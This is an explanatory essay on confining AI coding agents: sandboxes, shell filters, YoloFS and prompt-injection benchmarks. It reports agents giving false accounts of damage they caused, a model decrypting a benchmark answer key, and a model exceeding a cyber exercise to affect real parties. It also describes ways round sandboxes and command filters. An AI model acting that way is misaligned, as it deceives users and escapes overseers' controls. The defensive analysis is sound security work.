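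The agent can also download Rust packages, but only as source code that it compiles into its own program. In one test, it chose a package for reading a common data format, found that the package needed an experimental version of Rust, and switched to another. The agent avoided the install hooks that make npm packages risky.

The compiler is a weak point because it runs outside WebAssembly. Rust has a command that copies the contents of a file into a program during compilation. Unless the harness confines the compiler too, a program could use this command to read a file that the finished module isn't allowed to open.

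This design excludes a great deal of ordinary work:

- running Python, JavaScript or shell scripts;
- running a project's existing tests, unless they are in Rust and compile to WebAssembly;
- using packages that need a build script or a long chain of other packages;
- recording commits with Git or starting any other installed program;
- running a web server, a browser or a database, or testing code that connects to one.

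Developers could remove some of these limits by compiling more tools to WebAssembly. For example, a JavaScript interpreter can run inside a module. This would recreate the interpreter gap, but the gap matters less here because a script inside the module can't reach anything the module can't.

### Patterns in shell commands

Many harnesses instead compare the text of a shell command with a list of patterns. A rule might allow commands that begin with `cat` and block those that contain `rm`, which deletes files. Like verification, this check happens before the code runs, but it guarantees very little.

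Before running a command, the shell removes quotation marks, fills in variables and can insert the output of another command. For example, `r""m` runs the same program as `rm`. The filter and the shell can therefore interpret the same text differently. Native Client's rules about 32-byte blocks are designed to prevent this kind of mismatch between the instructions the validator checks and those the processor runs.

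Even when the filter parses the command correctly, the program's name doesn't determine what the command does. The search tool `find` has an option that deletes the files it finds, and Python can delete files without using `rm`. A rule that permits a harmless program can also fail, as happened with Snowflake's agent when a `cat` command contained a download.

A list of blocked patterns also permits anything its author didn't think of, whereas a verifier rejects anything it can't show to be safe. A harness could get closer to verification by accepting only single commands that run a program from a short list, with plain arguments and no variables or quotation marks. It would then need an accurate description of what each program does with each argument. That is feasible for `cat`, but for `npm test` the description would have to cover the whole project.

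### What the repair job could prove

Parts of the earlier repair job have specifications that a team could write down today:

| Part | What a check could establish | Specification it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| `package.json` | The agent has added one dependency and changed nothing else | A list of the fields that may change | Whether the package is a good choice |
| The edited test | All the earlier expected results are still there | A copy of the test from before the edit | Whether those results were right |
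| The date package | It can't open files or use the network | An empty list of imports, if it runs inside a WebAssembly module | Whether it calculates dates correctly |
| The test run | It stops within a fixed number of instructions | The number | Whether the repair works |
| The date function | It reads every valid date correctly | A full description of the accepted formats | Whether the user wants those formats |

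The function is the reason for the whole job, and it is the hardest part to specify. A natural first attempt is to require that turning any date *d* into text and reading it back gives the same date:

read(write(*d*)) = *d*.

Checking the round-trip rule doesn't require a proof. There are only 73,049 days from the start of 1900 to the end of 2099, so a test can try them all in a moment. But two functions that make matching mistakes would pass. If both put the month first, they will write 4 March 2026 as `03/04/2026` and read it back as 4 March, even if the project's users take that text to mean 3 April. The rule also doesn't cover text that isn't a valid date.

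A better specification would list the accepted formats, state which number comes first, and define how to handle 31 April. An agent could draft it, and another agent could look for cases it misses, as one did for SafeJIT's model of Linux. But if the first agent takes these rules from the issue report, the stranger who wrote the report has helped write the specification. The stranger might have written that 31 April should become 1 May, and the agent could then prove that the function does this for every year. The user has to decide whether the rule is right, though a page of date rules is easier to judge than the code that implements them.

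## Limiting what generated code can reach

A verifier needs a definition of safe code, and nobody has written one for most of what a coding agent produces. Confinement doesn't need one, because it lets any code run and limits the files, network and system functions the code can use. In the repair job, the same limits apply to the agent's edited test and to the date package, because the kernel checks each request regardless of who wrote the code or why.

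Someone still has to choose limits that are loose enough for the tests to run but tight enough to contain malicious code. Even good limits don't protect the files that the agent is supposed to change.

### Process sandboxes

A process sandbox runs code on the computer's ordinary kernel, which blocks any system call that the sandbox's policy forbids. Unlike a harness's checks, these limits also cover every process that a command creates.

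Linux has several mechanisms for building such a sandbox:

- seccomp filters system calls by type. It can forbid a process to open any file, but it can't allow a test file and block a password file, because the filter receives only the memory address of the file's name.
- Landlock restricts which files a process may use. A running process can add restrictions to itself but can never remove them.
- Bubblewrap starts a program with its own view of the file system. If the view leaves out the user's home folder, the program can't open anything there. Bubblewrap can also start a program without a network connection.

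The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which enforces a written policy. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Codex has changed its Linux design. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) lists Landlock as Codex's mechanism, but by June 2026 OpenAI's *Sandbox* instructed Linux users to install bubblewrap.

Process sandboxes start almost instantly and let the agent use the tools already on the computer. Their main practical drawback is that someone must choose the policy before the command runs. Zhong and colleagues point out that giving a bubblewrap sandbox access to another folder requires recreating the sandbox, and that loosening a Landlock policy requires restarting the process.

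The other weakness is that confined code still sends its permitted system calls to the kernel it shares with the rest of the computer. If the code exploits a flaw in that kernel, it may escape every limit the kernel enforces.

### Containers, gVisor and virtual machines

A container is a group of processes with its own view of files, processes and network. It packages software conveniently, but it uses the kernel of the host, the computer that runs the sandbox. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends stronger isolation for code that agents generate.

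gVisor, a sandbox from Google, puts a second kernel in between. This kernel is an ordinary program that handles most of the confined code's system calls itself and makes a smaller set of calls to the real kernel. Anthropic uses gVisor on its own servers when Claude runs code in claude.ai.

A virtual machine has its own complete guest kernel. A hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives it simulated hardware such as a disk and a network card. Code that takes over the guest kernel still has to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor or a simulated device to reach the host. A microVM is a virtual machine with few simulated devices, designed to start quickly.

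| Type | Kernel that handles the code's system calls | What the host still provides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | The host's | Existing files and tools, within the policy | Some tools fail under the policy |
| Container | The host's | Chosen folders, and many hardware details | Preparing an image with the right tools |
| gVisor | gVisor's, which calls the host's for some services | Chosen folders | Slower programs, if they make many system calls |
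| Virtual machine | Its own | Simulated devices and chosen folders | Starting and maintaining a second system |

In *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) measured five sandbox products on one Linux server. They ran the same Python workload a hundred times in each and counted the different system calls that reached the host. They also tested 14 kernel features that past attacks had used, and compared 28 pieces of information inside the sandbox with the host's.

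| Product | Type | Different system calls to the host | Attack-related features within reach, of 14 | Host details exposed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 | 0 |
| gVisor | gVisor | 41 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona | Container | 62 | 11 | 10 |

The number of system calls that reach the host closely follows the type of isolation, since a guest kernel handles most calls first. The number of attack-related features within reach doesn't closely follow the type of isolation, and arrakis had the most of these features despite making the fewest calls to the host. This was partly because its standard image let ordinary programs use the interface for creating further virtual machines. A reachable feature isn't necessarily exploitable, and an exploit in a virtual machine may affect only the guest kernel.

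The sandboxes differ more clearly in their published flaws. In the two years to May 2026, runc, which starts daytona's containers, had four flaws, all of which could let code escape. gVisor had three, none of which could let code escape. The hypervisors behind e2b and arrakis each had two, and three of those four could help an attacker reach the host. microsandbox's hypervisor had none, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count this in its favour because they found no sign that anyone systematically tests it for bugs.

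All five products also depend on the Linux kernel, which had about 3,500 published flaws in the same period. If an ordinary program can trigger one of these flaws, it may be able to use it to escape a container. A virtual machine has its own copy of the kernel, so the same flaw normally gives an attacker control of only the guest. gVisor keeps most of the relevant system calls from reaching the real kernel.

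A sandbox with stronger isolation can still start quickly. The software company LogRocket measured 717 milliseconds to create an e2b microVM, 742 for a daytona container and 2,437 for Modal's gVisor sandbox. These times also depend on each company's infrastructure, so they don't show how fast each technology is on its own. For a coding agent, a virtual machine's startup time is often a smaller problem than not having the user's tools and settings inside it.

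### Codex on Windows

In September 2025, Codex users on Windows had to either approve nearly every command or let Codex run without restrictions. OpenAI wanted Windows users to have the rules it already applied elsewhere, which let Codex read almost any file, write only in the workspace, and use the network only with permission.

OpenAI considered three Windows features for isolating Codex. It rejected AppContainer because that feature suits applications with known needs, and integrity labels because they would have opened the workspace to every low-integrity process. Windows Sandbox, a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop, offered strong isolation and was more compatible with ordinary software. But Codex has to work with the user's own project and tools, which the virtual machine doesn't contain, and Home editions of Windows don't include Windows Sandbox.

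OpenAI built its own sandbox for Codex from two Windows features, security identifiers (SIDs) and write-restricted tokens. A SID is the label Windows uses for a user or group in its permission lists. A program can also create a SID that belongs to no real user, and Codex creates one called `sandbox-write`. A token records a process's identity and rights. Codex starts commands with a write-restricted token, so Windows allows a write only if both the user who owns the token and at least one SID on the token's restricted list have permission.

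In the repair job, the checks work like this:

| The command tries to write to | Does the user have permission? | Does `sandbox-write` have permission? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edited test in the workspace | Yes | Yes, from the set-up program | Allowed |
| A hook in `.git` | Yes | No, the set-up program denies it | Refused |
| A letter in the user's Documents folder | Yes | No | Refused |
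| Another user's file | No | No | Refused |

The restricted list also contains the current login session and "Everyone", the Windows group for all users. By the same rule, a command can write to any folder that both the user and Everyone have permission to change, even outside the workspace, so how strict the sandbox is depends on the permissions already set on the computer.

### Why blocking the network needed another user

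OpenAI first tried to build the sandbox without administrator rights, so it could not add Windows Firewall rules. The prototype changed the settings that network tools normally read. It directed web traffic to an address where nothing was listening and put fake versions of some tools ahead of the real ones. Git and most package managers then failed, as intended. But a program could ignore these settings and open a connection itself, so the prototype could not keep malicious code, or even harmless code with its own networking, off the network.

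OpenAI couldn't write a firewall rule that blocked such connections for the sandbox alone, because Windows Firewall can't match a SID on a token's restricted list. A rule for `codex.exe` would miss the Python and Git processes that Codex starts, and a rule for `python.exe` would also block the user's own Python programs. A rule for the user's account would disconnect everything the user runs.

OpenAI therefore accepted that set-up would need an administrator prompt, and created two more Windows users. `CodexSandboxOffline` runs commands without network access, and a firewall rule blocks all its outgoing connections. `CodexSandboxOnline` runs commands that may use the network. Both still use the write-restricted token, so the double check on writes still applies.

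The new accounts created further work. Windows users normally can't read one another's profile folders, so the setup program has to give the sandbox users read access to the real user's files and to common program folders. It also has to store the new accounts' passwords where the sandbox can't read them. Codex, running as the real user, also couldn't reliably start a restricted process as a different user.

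In the finished design, the harness runs as the user, and a separate set-up program handles the steps that need administrator rights. To run a command, the harness starts a small program called the command runner under one of the sandbox accounts. The runner creates the restricted token and starts the command with it.

### Claude Code's process sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox has similar default limits on files, letting commands write in the workspace and read most of the computer, but it handles network access differently. On Linux, commands can reach the network only through a local connection to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that forwards traffic. The proxy allows connections to approved domains and prompts the user about new ones. It relies on the domain name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic. Anthropic warns that code may be able to use a permitted domain's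 name to reach a different server, and advises teams that need stronger protection to install a proxy that inspects encrypted traffic.

Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% with the sandbox. This figure measures interruptions, so it doesn't show how many harmful actions the sandbox stops. But the remaining prompts are more likely to concern something unusual, and users who see fewer prompts may read them more carefully.

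Some commands, such as those for Docker, the most common container software, can't work inside the sandbox. When a restriction causes a command to fail, Claude may retry it with a parameter named `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The request then goes through the normal permission process, and if it is approved, the command runs with the user's full access. This exception is useful for legitimate commands that fail in the sandbox, but an attacker can write a package that fails there on purpose, hoping Claude will rerun it outside.

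In the version that Anthropic documented in May 2026, administrators could turn this exception off with the setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands`, but could still list particular programs that always ran outside the sandbox. According to the same documentation, if the sandbox couldn't start, for example because bubblewrap was missing, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without the sandbox. The setting `failIfUnavailable` made it stop instead. An organisation that relies on the sandbox needs both settings.

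### Cowork and credentials kept outside

Developers can often judge whether a shell command is reasonable, but Anthropic didn't expect the office workers who use Claude Cowork to do the same, so it chose a boundary that doesn't depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, using Apple's or Microsoft's hypervisor. The virtual machine has its own Linux kernel, and the only folders it contains from the user's computer are the one the user selected and Claude's settings folder.

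The user's credentials stay in the host's keychain, the operating system's protected store for passwords. The virtual machine receives a separate token that has fewer rights and lasts for one session. Anthropic can cancel this token without affecting the user's own login. Malicious code in the virtual machine can't steal the original credentials because they never enter it. The agent loop later moved out of the virtual machine, but this protection still works because generated code still runs inside.

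Generated code can still reach the folder the user selects. Cowork lets users share it as read-only, as readable and writable, or as writable without permission to delete. Even without permission to delete, a program could replace a document's contents with nonsense. Cowork must also resolve symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations, before it checks a path, because a link inside the shared folder could lead to a file outside it.

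In Claude Code's web version, an agent can use a GitHub credential without holding it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a proxy that handles all communication with GitHub. Git inside the sandbox has a limited credential that only the proxy accepts. When the agent uploads its changes, the proxy checks that they are going to the permitted branch (a separate line of work in the project's history), then adds the real credential and forwards the request. An attacker who controls the sandbox can upload bad code to that branch but can't take the real credential and use it elsewhere.

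### Why file and network limits need each other

Suppose the date package in the repair job contains hostile code that runs when the tests load it. The code looks for the user's SSH key, a file that gives access to other computers, and tries to send it to the attacker. Its chances depend on both limits:

| | Network open | Network blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **No limit on files** | It reads the key and sends it at once | It adds a command to a shell start-up file, and the user's next terminal sends the key |
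| **Writes limited to the workspace** | It reads the key and sends it at once | It can read the key, but can't send it or change the start-up file |

Anthropic considers a sandbox effective only if it both blocks network access and limits file writes. Without the limit on writes, hostile code can write files that cause a program to run later outside the sandbox, and without the network block, it can read files and send them out.

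The strictest combination in the table still lets the code read the key, and Codex and Claude Code both allow broad read access by default. The code could copy the key into a test file in the workspace, where it would leave the computer with the next commit if no reviewer noticed. The code could also send the key out through a domain that the proxy permits. Both products have settings that block reads of credential files, which would prevent either leak. In Codex, for example, an administrator can make files that match a pattern unreadable while the rest of the workspace stays writable.

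The agent also needs the network to install the package. A harness could allow access to the package registry during installation and then run the tests offline. An install hook would still run while the registry was reachable, so the installation should not have access to credentials.

### 290 reports of damaged and leaked files

Attacks are a small part of what users report, although confinement is often presented as protection against attackers. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports cover 13 harnesses, and most came from GitHub's public issue trackers. Someone suffered harm in 158 cases, a researcher demonstrated an attack in 49, and the other 83 reports described weaknesses without a demonstrated effect.

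The researchers classified the first 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work. A report could have several causes:

| Cause | Reports, of 290 |
|---|---|
| The model did something the user did not intend | 130 |
| The model did not follow an explicit instruction | 56 |
| The model followed an attacker's hidden instruction | 21 |
| The harness's protections failed or did not apply | 147 |
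| The harness's fixed policy was too loose or too strict | 130 |
| The user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| The approval prompt did not show what would happen | 31 |

In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The shell uses `~` as shorthand for the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder instead. In 77 reports, the harness restricted its own file tools but not the shell, so an agent that couldn't read a file with the built-in tool could display it with `cat`.

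Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks, 44% involved overwriting or changing files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. About 42% of the harm was outside the project folder, and a sandbox that limits writes to the workspace would have prevented much of it. The rest was inside the project, where the agent needs write access. Where the outcome was known, 40% of the losses were wholly or partly permanent.

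Agents seldom noticed the damage. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. A user who relies on the agent's summary may therefore learn of the damage too late.

Sandboxes contributed to 41 reports. Some blocked test suites or builds, and the harness then offered to run the command again without the sandbox. Repeated offers led users to turn the sandbox off.

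Public reports can't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody counts the sessions in which nothing happened. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 61 about Codex reflect how many people use each tool more than how safe it is. People are also more likely to report a deleted home folder than a slightly damaged file. The study's more useful result is the range of causes, most of which don't involve an attacker.

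### Staging changes and undoing them

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS to protect the files that an agent may change. It is a layer in the Linux kernel between the agent's commands and the disk.

First, YoloFS stages changes. When a command edits a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the original alone. The agent's later commands get the new version, so work continues normally. At the end, the user reviews the changes and either commits them (applies them to the real files) or discards them.

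Second, YoloFS takes a snapshot after each command and gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can go back to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can return to them and the user can examine them.

Third, it controls access to each path. Reading a secret can't be undone, so YoloFS has to allow or block the read before it happens. If no rule covers the path, YoloFS pauses the program and prompts the user, who can answer once or set a rule for the future. The prompt names the file, so during `npm test`, for example, the user might learn that the tests are trying to read an SSH key, which the text of the command wouldn't show. If the user doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses access.

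YoloFS prevents an agent from committing its own changes or approving its own requests. It runs the agent's commands with a different view of the file system from the user's, and the kernel blocks both operations for any process that has the agent's view.

### How YoloFS keeps snapshots cheap

OverlayFS, a Linux feature, can also keep changes separate from the original files by storing them in a second set of folders that mirrors the originals. If a program renames a large video file, OverlayFS usually has to copy the whole video to its new location. Each snapshot adds another layer of folders, and the system may have to search every layer to find a file.

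YoloFS separates a file's name from its contents. It keeps a map in memory that links each changed path to one of three things: a new version in the separate store, an original file somewhere on the disk, or nothing, if the agent deleted it. Suppose the agent renames `dates.js` to `calendar.js` without editing it. YoloFS makes two changes to the map:

| Path | What the map contains |
|---|---|
| `calendar.js` | The original file at `dates.js` |
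| `dates.js` | Nothing |

The contents don't move until the user commits. YoloFS also writes each change to a log, and a snapshot is a marker in that log. To return to a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the map by replaying the log entries that led to that marker. If a command edits a file after a snapshot, YoloFS copies the file first, so the older version remains available. Ordinary file operations use only the current map, so they don't slow down as snapshots accumulate.

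In the researchers' tests, YoloFS's speed at reading and writing large files was within 2% of normal. It handled hundreds of snapshots, while OverlayFS failed at about 50. In a realistic job that involved building the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was an extra 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files.

### Results with hidden damage and routine work

To test whether agents would use this information, the researchers wrote 11 small projects. Each had a trap: a routine-sounding command, such as one to clean up or check the code's style, that also deleted or overwrote files. Some traps were in readable scripts and others in compiled programs.

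Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in ten of the 11 projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of those, the agent found that a style checker had deleted two files, considered this unusual, and went back to the previous snapshot.

In the remaining three, Claude accepted the damage because it looked like part of the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The changes were still staged, so the user could have rejected them. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it is unknown whether a real user would have done so.

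These projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so a deleted file is easy to notice in the short list of changes. A real installation can change thousands of files. An agent might also miss a subtler change, such as a test that still passes but no longer checks the right date.

A second experiment used 112 simple tasks, such as copying or renaming a file. The table compares results for three of the set-ups:

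| Set-up | Tasks completed | Average questions to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of questions for Claude Code, but Codex's own sandbox did equally well on that measure. Users learn different things from the two systems' questions, because YoloFS's are about a file and Codex's are about whether to run a command outside its sandbox. The commands in this test were up to 330 characters long.

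YoloFS doesn't control the network, and it can't recall an email or restore a deleted row in a remote database. It complements a sandbox that limits those effects. In the repair job, the sandbox would stop the date package from sending data, and YoloFS would let the agent or user undo the package's changes to the workspace.

### New parts and old versions

YoloFS adds about 2,700 lines of new code to the kernel, where a mistake could affect the whole computer. Anthropic has found that the parts it built itself failed more often than established ones. Hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor held up across its products, but a proxy it built checked where data was going and not whose account would receive it. Established parts have been attacked and repaired for years. They still have flaws, including published ones in runc and the hypervisors, but many people look for them.

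A mature part also protects users only if they have the repaired version. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the developers of runc and of the hypervisors behind e2b and arrakis nearly always released a fix on the day they announced a flaw. Products that include this software often waited much longer. When the study ended in May 2026:

- arrakis had used the same version of its hypervisor for 471 days. It had skipped 12 releases, including repairs for a critical leak and for a flaw that could let code escape.
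- e2b's version for customers' own servers had used the same hypervisor build for 399 days and lacked the repair for a serious flaw published 44 days earlier. Outsiders can't tell which version its cloud service runs.
- gVisor and daytona were up to date in their standard installations.

The delay comes from pinning a dependency to one version, which also protects a project from malicious updates. Pinning works only if somebody regularly reviews the pinned version and replaces it. The comparison also complicates the choice of technology, because daytona has the weakest type of isolation of the five but had every available patch, while arrakis had a stronger type with known vulnerabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov give no overall ranking, and a buyer needs to ask about both the design and the date of the last update.

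### Isolation hides activity from monitoring

Many companies install endpoint detection and response software, which monitors employees' computers for signs of an attack. It can normally record which programs start and which files they open. When corporate security teams evaluated Cowork, they found that this software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. It showed everything Claude did as the activity of one hypervisor process.

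Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this isn't live monitoring, so the logs can help an investigator reconstruct a leak but not stop it. A company could install monitoring inside the virtual machine, but code that took over the guest kernel could disable it. The hypervisor and a proxy outside the machine are safer places to record activity, although it is easier to observe disk and network traffic from there than to tell what a particular program is for.

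### When the settings are wrong

A sandbox can work as designed and still give code too much access. Anthropic warns that letting a sandboxed command contact Docker's control socket, a local connection for managing containers, effectively gives the command access to the whole host. The command can make Docker, which runs outside the sandbox, start a container with access to any folder on the host. Similarly, daytona starts every container in Docker's "privileged" mode, which turns off the default seccomp filter, and customers can't change this without editing the product's code.

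People can also be wrong about which limits are in force. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which it had told Claude there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the open internet.

Reading the settings file might not reveal such an error, so a harness can test the limits from inside the sandbox before each session. It could try to contact an outside server, read a dummy credential file and write to the user's home folder, and refuse to start the agent if any attempt succeeded. The test takes a few seconds and would also catch a sandbox that had failed to start. It covers only the actions somebody thought to try, so a team would need to add an attempt whenever it gave the agent another tool or folder.

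## Where the comparison with operating-system protections fails

The argument for applying operating-system protections to coding agents is by analogy: these protections brought run-time code generation under control in operating systems and browsers, so they should also work on agents, which generate code at run time. Security researchers often draw the comparison. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) treats prompt injection as the counterpart of memory corruption. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes research on prompt injection as an attempt to give language models their own Data Execution Prevention, the Windows form of W^X, but adds that the defences so far are not a robust boundary.

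The analogy works only if the conditions that made these controls effective also hold for agents. All four mechanisms require that the system can tell instructions from data, that harmful code is foreign to the program, and that an attacker must break a rule about execution to do harm.

| Mechanism | How it separates instructions from data | What it treats as foreign | The rule an attack has to break |
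|---|---|---|---|
| W^X | A permission bit on each memory page | New bytes that arrive as input | Nothing runs from a writable page |
| Code signing | A list of file types that need a signature | Code that no trusted party has signed | Nothing runs unsigned |
| JIT protections | Special pages for the compiler's output | Bytes that an attacker writes or slips into that output | Only the compiler produces new code |
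| Control-flow integrity | A graph of the program's code, with W^X underneath | Jumps that the developers did not intend | Execution stays on the graph |

### One operation for all text

Permission bits can separate instructions from data in a computer's memory because fetching an instruction and reading data are different operations, and the processor can block one while allowing the other.

A language model's only operation is to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the earlier tokens in its context. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C concludes that prompt injection may therefore never be fully mitigated.

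SQL injection is an older attack in which text typed into a web form becomes part of a database command. Developers fixed it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database separately. Narisetty and colleagues explain that this works because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser keep the two apart. English has no grammar that separates instructions from data, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues observe that in the older cases defenders did solve, structural fixes worked and detection failed.

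Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to prove that no amount of training can supply the missing structure. A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The word "delete" gets the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's issue report. Suppose half the text comes from each source, and a perfect statistician tries to determine the source from the model's internal numbers alone. The lowest possible error rate is

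error = ½ × (1 − *d*),

where *d* measures how far apart the numbers for trusted and untrusted text are. It is 1 if the two sets never overlap and 0 if they are identical. If *d* is 0.98, even the best detector mislabels 1% of the text.

The proof is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Pant and colleagues show that the numbers overlap when tokens enter the model, but they only assume the overlap remains in later layers, after the model has taken position and context into account. The assumption is plausible, since attackers can get models to drop a refusal by adding a string of meaningless characters to a request. Even if it is true, the theorem rules out only a guarantee, and a model without one might still fail very rarely.

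The theorem's security property is also modest. It requires only that a model make the same decisions about tool use and refusals when someone rewrites untrusted text without changing its meaning, for example in another encoding. A model that obeyed every injected instruction in every encoding would therefore satisfy it.

### Attempts to build in a separation

Researchers have tried to add the distinction between instructions and data through training or model design. Alam and colleagues describe StruQ, which puts instructions and data in separate channels and uses a model trained to follow only the instruction channel. Customers of a commercial model usually can't do this retraining. *ASIDE* (2025) changes the architecture by applying a fixed rotation to the embeddings of data, so a word in a document is represented by different numbers than the same word in an instruction.

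*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists "non-executable data blocks" among the possible designs still to be developed. The phrase could describe the NX bit, which makes an instruction fetch from a marked page fail. Existing designs for language models work differently. A role label or a rotated embedding gives the model better evidence about where text came from, but the model uses that evidence in the same prediction as the rest of its input.

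A stricter model could keep untrusted text out of the computations that choose its actions, and Pant and colleagues exempt such designs from their theorem. But a coding agent often has to base its actions on untrusted text. In the repair job, the stranger might report that the fault appears only in one time zone and that `TZ=Australia/Sydney npm test` reproduces it. The user wants the agent to follow this instruction, even though it comes from an untrusted source. A database doesn't have this problem, because there is never a good reason for a customer's name to change a query.

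Defenders can instead enforce the separation outside the model. Garby and colleagues label every value, and CXI puts a gate on every action. The theorem doesn't apply to this approach, but the approach helps less with the content of a patch, which has to depend on the report.

### How often injections succeed

A practical objection to this theory is that current models rarely fall for injections. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that none of the attacks in 129 browser scenarios worked on Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's own software. OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved. In *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) says that prompt injection is impossible to prevent in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

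*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 models. About 3% of the attempts succeeded. Every model failed at least sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the later Claude Opus 4.7, on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, Anthropic reports a success rate of about 0.1% for a single attempt and 5% to 6% after 100 attempts by an attacker who adapts to the results.

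Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, has newer results from another Gray Swan benchmark, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, they succeeded 9.2% of the time against the best model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the other companies' models.

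These rates are low for one user and one message, but the system card points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand people. At a rate of 0.1%, one of their agents would, on average, follow the email's instructions. Repeated attempts also improve the attacker's chances, whereas a processor blocks execution of a protected page every time.

A benchmark's results also depend on which attacks it includes. In July, Schneier quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By the time of the Fable 5.1 card, Gray Swan's test had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Other changes to the test may explain part of the increase.

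Coding tests show the effect of a better attacker much more clearly. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Gray Swan has since built an automated attacker for coding tasks and then a stronger version, trained for longer on more varied attacks. Each attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The last two columns show results with added probes, which inspect tool output for injected instructions before the model acts on it.

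| Model | Success rate, first attacker | Success rate, stronger attacker | Stronger attacker against probes | Scenarios with a success despite probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 had looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the first attacker but did worse against the second. Fable 5.1's results need careful interpretation because when a request looks like hacking, a classifier sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the run without probes, all of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. But users still receive Opus 4.8's answers, and the attacker succeeded directly against Opus 5 and Fable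 5.

Anthropic calls this a highly permissive test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers seldom know their target's exact set-up, and repeated attempts may expose them. But they can practise on their own copy of the same product. The table is a better guide to how far a determined attacker can get than to what to expect in ordinary use.

### Harmful code from the authorised author

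W^X and code signing are designed to block code that doesn't belong to the program. But when an agent causes harm, the harmful code usually comes from the agent itself, which the user authorised to write it.

Anthropic's phishing exercise is the clearest example of the comparison failing. A deceived employee pasted a prompt into Claude Code, and that prompt led Claude to send out cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

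The commands would have passed every check on origin, because the instruction came from the user and Claude wrote the commands itself. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same thing. After the exercise, employees discussed the working prompt on Slack until someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the thread to detect if an agent picked up the text.

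Harm can also start with the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, without any outside attacker telling it to.

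Anthropic has seen less dramatic cases in its own tests, including a model that worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key. This fits the company's observation that stronger models are better at finding unplanned routes to a goal. Training can accidentally encourage this. Some exercises used to train Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with different safeguards, rewarded it for guessing credentials, and related behaviour then appeared in other exercises. Anthropic removed the faulty exercises from later training.

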